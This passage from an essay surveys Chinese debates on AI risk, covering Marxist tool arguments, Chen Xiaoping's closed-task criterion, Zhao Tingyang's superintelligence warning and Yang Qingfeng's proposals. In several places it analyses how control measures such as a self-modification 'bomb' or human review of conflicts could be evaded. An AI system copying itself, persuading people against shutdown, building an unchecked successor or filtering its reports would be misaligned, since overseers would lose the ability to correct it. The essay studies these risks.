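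Zhai and Peng also leave out the worst case, an unconscious machine capable enough to displace people. They discuss unconscious machines that remain tools and conscious machines that inherit the world from us. A machine that displaced us without being conscious would not be a tool, and by their own standards it could not count as our descendant. Nobody would be left to benefit from whatever it did.

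Chinese philosophers have not settled the separate question of whether machines can be conscious. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, to defend the possibility. If functionalism is right, silicon might support consciousness as well as neurons do. In *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), Lin Zuoquan (2025) of Peking University reports surveys in which the public generally thought chatbots were conscious and experts generally disagreed. Even Zhao Tingyang, who fears superintelligence, associates the danger with machines becoming aware of themselves. Optimists and pessimists in China therefore both link consciousness to danger, which may explain why the debate focuses much more on what machines are than on what they might do.

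### Marx on machinery

Marxists who call AI a tool also draw on Marx's account of machinery to explain its dangers. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that machinery in itself shortens working time, lightens labour and adds to the producers' wealth, but that its capitalist use lengthens the working day, makes the work more intense and turns the producers into paupers. He concluded that workers had to learn to attack the way society uses machines rather than the machines themselves.

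Yuan Wei (2021), who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, extends this to AI in *人工智能:统治人类还是服务人类?* ("Is AI to rule or serve human beings?"). The steps are as follows:

1. The harm that machinery does comes from its use, as Marx showed.
2. AI is a machine, "machine 2.0", which replaces some mental labour as well as physical labour. It cannot rule anyone.
3. How people use it depends on who owns it and on what their society values.
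4. The mode of production, capitalist or socialist, determines both.
5. Whether AI serves people or endangers them therefore depends on the mode of production.

Yuan concentrates on the second step. He argues that practice (实践), or deliberately changing the world, sets humans apart. Marx observed that the worst architect is better than the best bee in that he has already built the house in his head. Yuan says AI has no such plan and carries out instructions within limits that people set. He also says it has no needs, and in this respect ranks it below animals, which at least want food and drink. Through practice, people also learn from what they work on, whereas he thinks "deep learning" merely fits a particular procedure to a particular setting.

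From the third step on, the argument becomes political. Yuan expects that under capitalism AI will put many people out of work and make the rich richer, until a small elite upgrades its bodies and genes and controls everyone else. Rival capitalist states would also build intelligent weapons, which he thinks is the real reason AI might lead to the extinction Stephen Hawking feared. He expects the same machines to give everyone more free time under socialism. Yuan admits that some risks would remain, for example if individuals used AI to attack one another, but he considers them small and controllable. He concludes that China's system gives it an unmatched advantage in avoiding the dangers, so it should seize the opportunity to develop AI.

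Liu Haijun shares this conclusion but takes loss of control more seriously. When capital uses AI to make a profit, he writes, the probability of losing control "tends to infinity", presumably meaning that it is almost certain. Capitalists competing for profit will ignore the interests of workers, society and even their own class. But he thinks only people have interests, so an intelligent machine would not be acting for itself, and any threat from it would really come from the people whose rivalry produced it. His solution is public ownership, which he expects automation to make natural, because nobody needs to keep others away from goods that are no longer scarce.

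Liu is worried about competition, as Vinge was, and an owner who did not have to beat a rival to market could do more testing. But public ownership only changes who chooses the system's goals, and perhaps how patiently they build it. It does not ensure that the system does what they meant. If a public hospital told an AI system to shorten its waiting list, the system might do so by making it harder for patients to join, if that was the quickest way. Those patients would go untreated even though nobody profited from it.

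The history of other dangerous technologies does not support the Marxist argument either. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to the Soviet state. Liu writes that countries would have no fundamental conflicts of interest without private ownership, but Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries were socialist and had nuclear weapons. A Marxist could reply that neither society had fully escaped the pressures of a capitalist world. That may be right, but it would also apply to China today, where private companies build many of the leading AI systems and compete for customers. Liu himself says that anything could happen while capitalist competition continues worldwide, which implies that socialism in China alone would not make China safe.

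Liu's best answer to the hospital example would be that a machine without interests cannot come into conflict with people. But this repeats the argument from consciousness and has the same gap. The Marxist account explains well why people might misuse AI or build it carelessly, but it relies on the argument from consciousness to rule out other dangers.

Some other Chinese scholars reject steps in Yuan's and Liu's arguments. In *通用人工智能會預設一種“公理化”的普遍性嗎?* ("Does AGI presuppose an 'axiomatic' universality?"), Wu Jing (2023) argues that the general knowledge produced by large language models is itself an expression of the global spread of capitalist production. If so, changing a machine's owner would not make it neutral, and Marx's distinction between the machine and its use would not help much. In *人工智能风险研究* ("AI risk research"), Wang Yanyu (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubts that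 existing institutions could contain the danger from strong AI, partly because ethical rules lack binding force and companies fail to regulate themselves.

Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, disputes the idea behind "machine 2.0". In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI"), he describes the common view that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages in the steady improvement of a tool. He thinks there is a break where a tool becomes an agent, and another where a superintelligent agent becomes a knower in its own right. A person who gives a system a broad goal and lets it choose the steps cannot predict from the instruction what the system will do. This weakens a reply Yuan could make, that today's agents still follow instructions.

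### Tasks that people can close off

Engineers have more modest reasons for scepticism. In 2016 科技导报, a Chinese science magazine, interviewed the computer scientist Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University under a heading to the effect that the singularity had not yet arrived. Deng divided intelligence into perceptual, cognitive and creative kinds, and said machines had come close to people only in perception, such as recognising objects and speech. He was judging the machines of 2016, and newer systems have long since passed the limits he described.

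Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, argues in *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新* ("Logical enhancement of large language models and industrial innovation driven by AI", 2024) that AI methods are reliable only where a task is closed or where people can make it so. This criterion does not depend on the date. To close a task, people must describe it in a formal language that leaves nothing uncertain, then write down enough knowledge for a machine to decide whether any set of conditions in that language guarantees any given goal. Methods that learn from data need data that cover the task, and Chen argues that nobody can collect enough for a task that is not closed.

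Go can meet the criterion, though not in the most obvious way. A standard formula for planning gives the value Q of taking action *a* in position *s*:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of a position that might follow, T is the probability of reaching it, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The trouble is T. The position a player faces next depends on the opponent's reply, and no program can know every opponent. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned by playing itself, uses a different formula:

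Q(s, a) = Σ V(s′) / N(s, a)

The program tries the move N times in its own search and averages the estimated chance of winning in the resulting positions. If four tries give 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the move is worth 0.6. The calculation no longer includes the unknown opponent, and Chen calls this the first successful case of closing an open task. Simulated replies can replace the opponent's because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a move that works against very strong replies will usually work against anyone's.

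AlphaGo Zero also poses a problem for Yuan Wei's argument. Chen says the program overturned human knowledge of Go and created new knowledge. People had set its procedure, as Yuan insists, but they did not know which moves it would find.

Ordinary language does not meet the criterion, since people can talk about anything and often leave the important part unsaid. Large language models learn which words tend to follow which, and Chen collects cases where this goes wrong. In a 2023 test, a researcher put 27 negation signs in front of a statement and asked a model how many there were. It answered 28, which would turn a denial into an assertion. In another test, GPT-4 had to find which subsets of a list of even numbers add up to 37. None do, but the model kept offering answers. In 2024 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked a model how many crossings a farmer needs to take two chickens over a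 river in a boat that holds one person and two animals. The model answered at least five, but the farmer needs only one.

Some researchers responded to Chen's side of the debate by arguing that bigger models and more training would fix such mistakes. Chen replies that a model's "reasoning" differs in kind from logic. Logic preserves truth and sometimes yields no conclusion, whereas a model always produces the statistically likely continuation. He applies a strict standard from computer science, under which a program is reliable at a task only if it is always correct, so improving from 80 to 99 per cent accuracy would not be enough. He also cites a study in *Nature* that found larger models can be less reliable than smaller ones.

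The mistakes Chen cites are now dated. DeepSeek released R1 the month after his article appeared, and models have since solved far harder mathematics than counting negation signs. Still, no one has shown that a large language model meets his standard of always being correct at anything as broad as conversation. A singularity, though, does not require guaranteed correctness. Human scientists make mistakes constantly and still advance science, and a machine that was wrong one time in a hundred could outdo them if it worked fast enough and checked its results.

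General-purpose systems already do useful work on tasks that nobody has closed. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026) is a fourteen-chapter introductory textbook that the model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote on the day of its public release. No one could have specified beforehand every sentence that might belong in such a book. Chen could point out that the lecturer reviewed the text, so its reliability still depended on a person, and that writing a textbook is very different from running a laboratory. Agents that act on computer networks are a harder case for him, and some of the incidents of 2026 involved agents that went beyond the limits of their tests. Unreliability in an open setting is a reason for more concern about control, because the system can act and nobody can guarantee what it will do.

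*Caging AI* proposes a different limit, that AGI cannot innovate about things independent of human knowledge without external experiments. That seems plausible, since nobody can discover a new particle just by reading existing books. But human scientists need experiments too, and a system with access to a laboratory could run them. The limit would slow an intelligence explosion wherever progress depends on slow experiments, but would matter less for software, which a machine can test on itself.

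Chen's criterion is more convincing as advice on building controllable systems. For factories, he proposes first closing off one part of an industry, if necessary by changing the equipment and production process. A language model then only translates the user's request into the formal language. An engineer confirms that the translation is faithful, and a separate reasoning program, which people have checked for logical errors, solves the problem. Chen concedes that the engineer and the model may both overlook a mistranslation, but otherwise people can explain and control the reasoning. A manufacturer that needs 99.9 per cent accuracy has good reason to accept these restrictions, but a company selling an assistant that can do anything would have to give up its product to meet them.

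## The warning that superintelligence would end human history

Zhao Tingyang shares the sceptics' view that today's machines follow rules without having minds. But he disagrees with them about the future, and thinks that a machine could one day begin to reflect on its own rules and replace them, after which people would no longer make history. Zhao is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution in Beijing, and made his name in political philosophy. *Tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven") is his proposal for a world political order that leaves no one outside it. According to the Berggruen Institute's short profile *Tingyang Zhao*, he offers it as an alternative to Kant's idea of perpetual peace and as a way past the "clash of civilizations" that the American political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted.

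His alarm is unusual in China. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* describes much less panic over existential risk there than in the West.

### Four near worries and a distant one

In a long 2018 essay, Zhao divided the dangers of AI into near and distant ones. The division echoes Confucius's saying that people who give no thought to what is distant will find worries close at hand. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, introduced an English translation and summarised the argument in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his newsletter on Chinese AI.

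Zhao's four near-term worries are self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. He says self-driving cars pose a paradox distinct from the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. Unlike the bystander, a car maker must decide in advance for every car it sells. On unemployment, he argues that Marx failed to predict high technology. This matters for the Marxist case that AI is safe under the right owners. Marx's workers had power over factory owners because the owners needed their labour, and they would lose that power if machines did the work.

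All of these could happen even if machines remain tools. The distant worry is superintelligence, which Zhao regards as an existential risk. It would require a machine to become something other than a tool.

### From following rules to making them

Zhao developed the distant worry in a 2019 paper and then in a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Xuejian Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review, explains the title. The myth is the arrival of a machine that displaces people as the subjects of their world, and the elegy is for what then becomes of them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

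1. Present AI is a Turing machine, which follows rules and has no point of view of its own.
2. A machine might acquire self-consciousness, and with it the ability to examine its own system as a whole. Zhao calls this a super Turing machine and credits it with free will.
3. If it also invented a language as capable as human language, it could reinterpret and rebuild every program, including its own.
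4. It could then change its programs, and society's norms as well, to suit its own needs or greatest benefit.
5. People would no longer set the terms of their own existence, and might cease to exist.

For Zhao, the singularity is the point at which a machine becomes able to reflect on itself, and its calculating speed matters much less. Zhao (2019) writes in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger will come "from its self-consciousness rather than its capacity". Good and Kurzweil both describe accelerating progress, but by Zhao's account a machine could become far more capable and still be harmless.

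The game of Go illustrates the point about language. A program that knows only Go can represent every legal position but not the question of whether Go is worth playing. People can use Chinese or English to discuss anything, including the rules of the discussion, and a machine with such a language could discuss its own instructions too. In 2019 this was a remote prospect. Today's language models discuss their instructions fluently, though in human languages rather than one they invented. Philosophers of consciousness dispute whether the models are reflecting when they do so.

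The claim about Turing machines is less convincing. Xuejian Zhou reports Zhao's view that these machines cannot deal effectively with infinity or with "self-correlation", which seems to mean referring to themselves. Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a device that reads a symbol on a tape, looks up in a fixed table what to write and where to move, and repeats. Given enough tape and time, it could run any program that an ordinary computer can.

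A related theorem shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of the result, running for ever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs for ever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and no one has shown that people escape Turing's limit. A machine can still inspect its own code, because computers store programs in the same memory as data. Since the 1940s, programmers have known how to make a program read and rewrite itself. A machine may therefore be able to rewrite its own rules without becoming a super Turing machine, so the danger Zhao describes could come from the kind of machine he considers safe.

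### Why people would stop making history

Zhao calls an event ontological if it changes how people exist and not just what they own or know. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two versions of his definition in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. In 2022 he defined an ontological event as one that begins a new problem and becomes a new origin for human life and thought. In 2023 he defined it by scale, as an invention, belief or institution powerful enough to transform the structure of a civilization. Agriculture and writing presumably meet both definitions.

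He also describes an "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级), which happens when an invention opens up a new way of living and so defines a new possible world. Humans have made every upgrade so far. A self-conscious superintelligence could make the next one, and people would then live in a world whose rules it had made. Human history could end in this sense without people dying out, just as the Ming villagers do not die out in *The Morning Star of Lingao*.

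In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The coming of a post-Anthropocene civilization and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), the philosopher Wang Xingfu (2023) writes that a machine with human-like consciousness would not have our physical limits of memory and stamina. He asks whether it would dethrone humans and take their place.

However, superior ability does not bring power by itself, just as the best player in a chess club does not necessarily run the club. Zhao's argument that a cleverer being would make the rules therefore depends on his fourth premise, that it would have needs of its own and would remake society to meet them. He gives less support for this premise than for the others, and mostly claims only that it could happen.

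The possibility of a loss may be enough to justify the warning if the loss would be permanent. The Berggruen Institute lists an essay by Zhao in a Chinese volume on AI under the title "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble", and simple arithmetic supports that claim. If every major invention carried a 1 per cent chance of ruin, people would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them. This assumes the risk stays constant. If people learned enough from each invention to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent. Zhao's opponents can reasonably say that people have usually learned in this way, and he can answer that they learned from accidents they survived.

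Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, makes a different objection in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"). He grants that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy people. But he thinks popular opinion is contradictory, since people deny that human nature must change and then despair because machines are improving. He adds that people have raised their own intellectual powers while inventing these machines, and that gene editing now lets them consciously take part in their own evolution. He therefore sees grounds for optimism.

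Han is right that Zhao compares a machine that keeps improving with a human being who changes little, but software can improve much faster than people can. A change to human genes takes about twenty-five years to produce an adult, whereas developers can train and release several generations of software in two or three years. Han's hope would be more plausible if people could merge with machines, as Kurzweil expects, but it is unclear how much of the resulting mind would be human.

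### What makes the machine dangerous

Ding asks in the title whether Zhao is the Bostrom of China. Zhao and Bostrom agree that superintelligence could end humanity, but they disagree about what would make it dangerous. Bostrom thinks the danger comes from mismatched goals, whether or not the system is conscious, while Zhao thinks a machine without self-consciousness remains a tool, however capable it is.

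This leads them to opposite views on teaching machines human values. Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence might learn what people value and act on it. Zhao argues that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on them. He has a point, since people who share the same values have fought over land, honour and God for thousands of years, and a machine that learned to want what we want might compete with us for it. But a machine can learn what people value in order to serve them, without wanting those things for itself, as a doctor can relieve a patient's craving without sharing it. A machine can also do harm without being hostile, as in the hospital waiting list example.

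Zhao's view is closer to Bostrom's if self-consciousness means only that a system can represent and change its own rules. Self-consciousness in this sense requires no inner experience and resembles recursive self-improvement. But Bostrom argues that a system will normally protect its existing goals when it improves itself, because a future version with other goals would not achieve the present ones. Zhao expects it to use its freedom to choose new rules. Developers who followed Bostrom would worry most about getting the original goals right, but on Zhao's account even perfect original goals might not last.

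### Energy, a bomb and a world order

Zhao does not simply despair. Ding lists three conditions that he thinks people must meet to be safe from a superintelligence.

The first is boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines do not have to compete for resources. This would remove one motive for conflict, but any finite supply would run short if demand kept doubling. People use about 20 trillion watts. The Earth receives nearly 9,000 times that from the Sun, whose total output is about 20 trillion times human use. If a machine economy started at our present consumption and doubled every two years (an invented rate), it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 26 years and the Sun's entire output after about 88. Construction would surely slow its growth before then.

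Abundance would also leave other motives in place. Even with free electricity, a system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, and it may need land, metals or chips. Zhao himself attributes hostility to human desires, and rich people still fight over rank. Engineers could at least work towards this condition without anyone's permission, since most governments want cheap energy. But the first result might be faster AI development, which is partly limited by energy.

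His second condition is a kind of bomb inside the machine that destroys the system if it tries to modify its own programming. A crude version is easy to build with a program that computes a short fingerprint of its own code, compares it with a stored copy, and erases everything if the two differ. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses a "Gödel bomb" that is very probably the same idea. The logician Kurt Gödel built a mathematical statement that refers to itself, and the bomb's trigger would likewise have to cover attempts to tamper with itself.

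The bomb suits Zhao's diagnosis because it targets the moment when the machine starts to remake its rules. But a learning system changes constantly, so its designers would have to specify in advance which changes are forbidden. A superior mind could also leave its own code alone and write a second system without a bomb, or persuade an engineer that the bomb was faulty. If the danger lies in badly chosen goals, as Bostrom thinks, the machine could do enormous damage without altering its program, so the bomb would never go off. Every developer in the world would also have to install one, and competition would favour those who left it out, as Vinge said of built-in rules. Yang says the proposer of the Gödel bomb has since abandoned it.

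The third condition is political. Zhao believes that only a *tianxia* system could manage the world's technological risks. He takes the model from the Zhou dynasty, which held many small states together under one king three thousand years ago, and he wants a modern equivalent that protects the shared interests of all peoples without excluding any. Xuejian Zhou explains that such a system would restrain capital and power, and could use global authority to limit high-risk behaviour. The system would apply to both private companies and rival states, which now do the most to speed up AI.

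This is the best of the three conditions because it does not require anyone to outwit a superintelligence. A world authority would deal with people before they built one. The largest AI systems need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily than they could determine a machine's goals. Once a superintelligence existed, though, *tianxia* would offer little protection against it. The authority would be only as clever as its human members, and if it ran the superintelligence itself, whoever controlled the authority would have more power than any emperor has had.

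Nobody is in a position to create it. The governments with the most advanced AI would give up the most by joining, and each would gain by being the last to join. Foreign critics such as the political scientist William Callahan have also suspected that *tianxia* would in practice be a hierarchy with China at the top, and that suspicion would make the United States unlikely to be a founding member.

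A treaty limited to dangerous AI would be easier to reach than a new world order, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. Most countries have kept to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If Zhao is right about superintelligence, the world might not survive even one such exception, though it has survived four with nuclear weapons.

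### Breaks in the path

Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who rejects the idea that superintelligence would just be a better tool, has taken Zhao's warning furthest. He disputes the view that technology will progress smoothly to superintelligence. One version of that view treats superintelligence as the last step in a series that includes the programmable computer, machine learning, deep learning and the instruction-tuned model, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

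Yang compares the actual development of AI with the bursting of bubbles in boiling water. He could have taken the comparison further. Water on a stove warms steadily, and its temperature shows nothing unusual until it boils. Steady progress on AI tests is likewise not evidence against a sudden change in what AI is, and people who take it as a sign that they will have plenty of warning may be mistaken.

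Yang's main technical example is RT-2, a robot-control model that Google DeepMind trained on robot movements and on pictures and text from the internet. RT-2 could handle objects that were missing from its robot data and, by reasoning in steps, work out which object could serve as an improvised hammer. Yang sees a degree of subjectivity emerging in this behaviour. But a supporter of the tool view could describe RT-2 as a tool that works in more situations, and the experiment does not show which description is right.

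Yang thinks the deepest break concerns human existence. He accepts Zhao's phrase "upgrade of existence" for ordinary AI but finds it too gentle for superintelligence, because an upgrade suggests continuity. He proposes "leap of existence" instead, modeled on Kierkegaard's leap of faith, in which Abraham trusts God even when God orders him to sacrifice his son. People can trust today's AI conditionally, Yang writes, but they may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally.

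That is a bleak view of safety, whether or not he intends it to be. Abraham's trust turns out well because, in the story, God is good. Trusting a machine does not make it trustworthy, and people who cannot check or correct it are in the position that Bostrom and Zhao want to avoid.

Yang is clearer in a thought experiment about shutdown. People can throw away a broken tool without owing it an explanation. A superintelligence that learned of a plan to switch it off might freeze in fear and wait, copy itself elsewhere, or talk people out of it. Yang would like it to switch itself off instead, for the sake of the people who asked, an act he likens to human self-sacrifice.

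### Yang's survey of the remedies

Yang distinguishes three meanings that researchers in different fields give to the risk of superintelligence. Philosophers discuss an "existential problem", social scientists an "ontological risk" and natural scientists a "catastrophic risk". Yang and colleagues use "ontological" for changes in how people exist, including an enforced symbiosis with intelligent systems. The distinction matters because one kind of harm can occur without another. For example, a machine could run a comfortable world in which nobody died but no human decision mattered, and a safety team that counted only deaths would report no catastrophe.

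Yang reviews four technical proposals for addressing catastrophic risk. The first is Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals in the world. Yang notes that critics often call it too idealistic, which is understandable because companies can more easily sell an assistant that acts than one that only advises.

He thinks superalignment, the effort to align systems smarter than their supervisors, has the firmest logical basis, because many scholars already consider alignment the best way to manage weaker AI. Paradoxically, it requires the weak to defeat the strong. This is sometimes possible, because an answer can be easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is extremely hard, for example, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. There would be no such quick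 way to check a superintelligence's plan for an economy.

Another proposal is to sabotage the machine through its diet, by feeding it synthetic data until it suffers "model collapse". A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a model estimates the spread of some data from *n* examples, generates *n* new examples from its estimate, and learns the next time only from those. With the usual estimate, the expected variance after *k* rounds is

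σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

where σ² is the original variance. With 100 examples a round, it falls by half in about 69 rounds. Rare cases vanish first, and the model eventually produces more and more of the same. Yang calls the method controversial. A developer could avoid collapse by keeping real data in the mixture, and a system intelligent enough to need sabotaging could probably recognise bad data.

The last proposal Yang lists is to weaken a superintelligence through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one and usually ends up less capable. But the original model would still exist, and companies use distillation to spread capability. DeepSeek, for example, released several small models trained on R1's answers.

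Yang proposes that a superintelligence should take Kant's idea of treating "humans as ends" as its supreme principle, and therefore shut itself down on request without persuading anyone or copying itself. This describes the behaviour people want but not how to produce it, which is the original alignment problem. The principle could even give a system a reason to resist shutdown. A system that ran a country's hospitals and sincerely treated patients as ends might conclude that obeying a rash shutdown order would kill them. To be reliable, it would have to obey even when it believed that people were making a mistake.

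His 2026 book, *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses*, seems to recognise part of this difficulty. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Yang argues that the greatest threat is autonomous logic rather than malevolence, and that even an aligned system could cause a "civilizational reset" by carrying out human goals without limit. On this point he is closer to Bostrom than to Zhao. He concludes that technical remedies need help from philosophy and an ethical compact between people and machines.

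In a recommendation used in the publisher's publicity, Zhao calls the book timely and of great value, but adds that every strategy has shortcomings and may prove ineffective, and that "hopefully time will be willing to wait for humanity". Such doubts are unusual in publicity, and they suggest that he no longer considers the three safety conditions he once proposed sufficient, if he ever did.

Yang (2026) is less pessimistic in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas"), which argues that a superintelligence might solve problems of existence as well as cause them. Elsewhere he compares it to the god that Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve a stuck plot. The comparison also reflects his worry, because the human characters no longer decide how the play ends once the god arrives.

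### Fudan's report on ethics

The Fudan report, which Yang led, turns these ideas into policy proposals. Yang's team prepared it for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference, with advisers from several universities and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. They reject the assumptions that AI develops continuously, that regulators can sort it into levels, and that it is a tool. They describe superintelligence as a new subject that is restructuring the forces and relations of production. Yuan Wei and Liu Haijun used the same Marxist vocabulary to rule out that conclusion.

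Yang and colleagues' objection to levels is partly a criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which grades uses of AI as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk. They point out that the technical standards for the upper grades did not appear on schedule. Their deeper complaint is that a superintelligence would change the whole setting in which people use anything. They call this "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place inside shared, protective spheres. Unlike grades, the idea accounts for the difficulty of opting out of one's surroundings. But it is hard to say what test would show that a sphere had become too dangerous, whereas a regulator can test a medical device against a grade.

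For practical control, they propose an "Ethicist AI" built around contracts between people and machines. It would monitor ethical friction as it happened, suspend any conflict and leave the final decision to people. The suspension relies on four-valued logic. In ordinary logic, every statement is either true or false, and a contradiction implies every conclusion, so a machine with two conflicting orders could justify anything. The best-known four-valued system, by the American logician Nuel Belnap, adds the values "both" and "neither", which let a computer record a conflict without drawing absurd conclusions from it.

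Referring conflicts to people could work well for a machine that is honest and not too fast. A hospital robot with contradictory instructions about a patient, for example, could stop and call a doctor. But a superintelligence would decide which conflicts were worth reporting, so people would have the final decision only on those. It might also face thousands of conflicts in the time a committee needed to discuss one.

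Yang writes that only a handful of scholars take superintelligence seriously as a problem, and that most people think of it as a product of the media and the imagination. His group's previous report on the subject, from April 2025, is titled *ASI: The Minority Report*.

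## Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist views of machine minds

Zhao's essay on technology as a dangerous gamble appears in the same volume as some of the calmest Chinese writing about superior machines. The editor, Bing Song, a former lawyer and banker who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, traces this calm to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. In her essay for Noema, she writes that all three traditions do not place humans above all other beings, regard change as normal, and hold that moral work begins with the self.

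### The old texts behind the thesis

Non-anthropocentrism is the view that humans are not supreme among beings. Song finds it in the triad of heaven, earth and man, which comes from the *Book of Changes*, a divination manual nearly three thousand years old. Heaven here means roughly the sky and the order of the seasons. People stand between heaven and earth and prosper by following the patterns of both, as farmers do when they sow in spring. Laozi, the legendary founder of Daoism, taught that man follows earth, earth follows heaven, and heaven follows the *dao* (道, "way"), which follows only itself. The Confucian scholar Zhang Zai (1020–1077) called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. Buddhists believe that every sentient being has Buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment, and that a human in this life may be an animal in the next.

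The *Book of Changes* also teaches that change is normal. To consult it, people toss coins or sort plant stalks until they arrive at one of 64 figures, each a stack of six broken or unbroken lines. Some lines then turn into their opposites, forming a different figure. Even the last of the 64 is named "Not Yet Completed". Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, who translated the book into German: "There is no situation without a way out." The corresponding idea in Buddhism is impermanence. Whatever arises from causes will pass away, including the self people suppose they have.

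The *Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic, teaches that everyone from the emperor to the common people should treat self-cultivation as the root of everything else. Daoists and Buddhists have their own disciplines of self-restraint and introspection. Song concludes that people will not create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves, and that humans may be "the crux of the problem".

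### Seventeen contributors

Song's thesis grew out of workshops that her centre began holding in late 2017. The centre asked AI scientists and philosophers how new technology was changing humans, nature and machines, what ethical framework should govern relations between people and machines, which human values machines should have, and what Chinese philosophers should study next. According to the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, sixteen scholars spoke at a workshop at Peking University, where the scientists answered the philosophers' questions.

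CITIC Press, the Chinese publisher of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, released the resulting book in early 2020. The Berggruen Institute's press release, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, lists seventeen contributors, including Zeng Yi, who wrote about people and AI living in harmony. The English volume, Song's *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), is about half as long. It has chapters by eight of the seventeen and one by the American sinologist Roger Ames, but none by Zeng. The organisers chose all the contributors, so the books do not establish what Chinese philosophers in general believe. Still, the contributors disagree with one another enough to cast some doubt on Song's thesis.

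### Li Chenyang and the end of humanity

Li Chenyang, a Confucian philosopher who teaches in Singapore, uses "the end of humanity" to mean both humanity's stopping point and its purpose.

Li begins by arguing that people have always looked for something that makes them special and have kept losing it. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave humans the same kind of ancestry as other animals, and Freud doubted that reason governs the mind. The Confucian thinker Mencius, in the fourth century BC, pointed to the alarm and compassion that anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well. Xunzi, another Confucian, pointed a century later to people's ability to form communities. Li replies that engineers can program medical robots to respond to suffering and military robots to coordinate, and can reproduce in a machine whatever else people think is unique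 to them. In his view, the ideal of a humanity with its own essence therefore ends, though the species may continue.

Li reasons that to be alienated is to be cut off from what you really are, so people who never had a fixed essence have lost nothing and should celebrate. He thinks they will probably merge with AI, and quotes Kurzweil on the prospect.

Mencius would probably object that he was talking about a feeling, and that a robot can stop when it detects suffering without having that feeling. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, makes a similar point about Li's suggestion that care robots should have a "heart". The Chinese word *xin* (心), often translated "heart-mind", covers thought, emotion and desire, which Chinese philosophers do not separate from the body. She asks whether a being without feeling can have empathy at all. For anyone worried about control,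 though, it matters more whether the robot still acts kindly in situations its makers never imagined.

Li's consolation also has little to do with survival. A man who learns that his neighbour is stronger loses a reason for pride, but he has as much reason to want to live as before and may have a new reason to protect himself.

Li draws on the other meaning of "end" to argue that advanced AI must have the benefit of humanity as its primary goal. For care robots he favours a Mencian approach, in which a ban on harm overrides everything else. For most other machines he prefers Xunzi's approach, in which a robot obeys social rules much as a driverless car obeys traffic rules. He admits that a machine of the second kind would pursue any goal it was assigned, which makes its behaviour depend heavily on the people who assign the goal.

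Li argues that people are nothing special but also demands that machines put people first. These positions can be reconciled through the Confucian doctrine of graded love. Mencius taught that a good person is affectionate to family, humane to other people, and careful with things. A mother puts her own child first without believing that the child outranks all others, and people can put humanity first in the same way. Li uses the doctrine to admit AI into moral life by degrees, first as a thing that people value and perhaps later as something they care about as they do about one another. But the doctrine also weakens Song's first reason for calm, because someone who has given up every claim to human supremacy can be just as frightened for her children.

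Di Toro's title comes from Confucius's remark in the *Analects*, his collected sayings, that the morally noble person (*junzi*) is not a tool. Xunzi wrote that one should follow the Way and not the ruler. A machine that followed these teachings would refuse a wicked order from its owner, which is attractive, but it might also resist a shutdown order, as might a machine guided by Yang Qingfeng's Kantian principle. Confucians who hope for a machine that is both virtuous and obedient may have to choose between the two qualities.

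### Family, learning and old age

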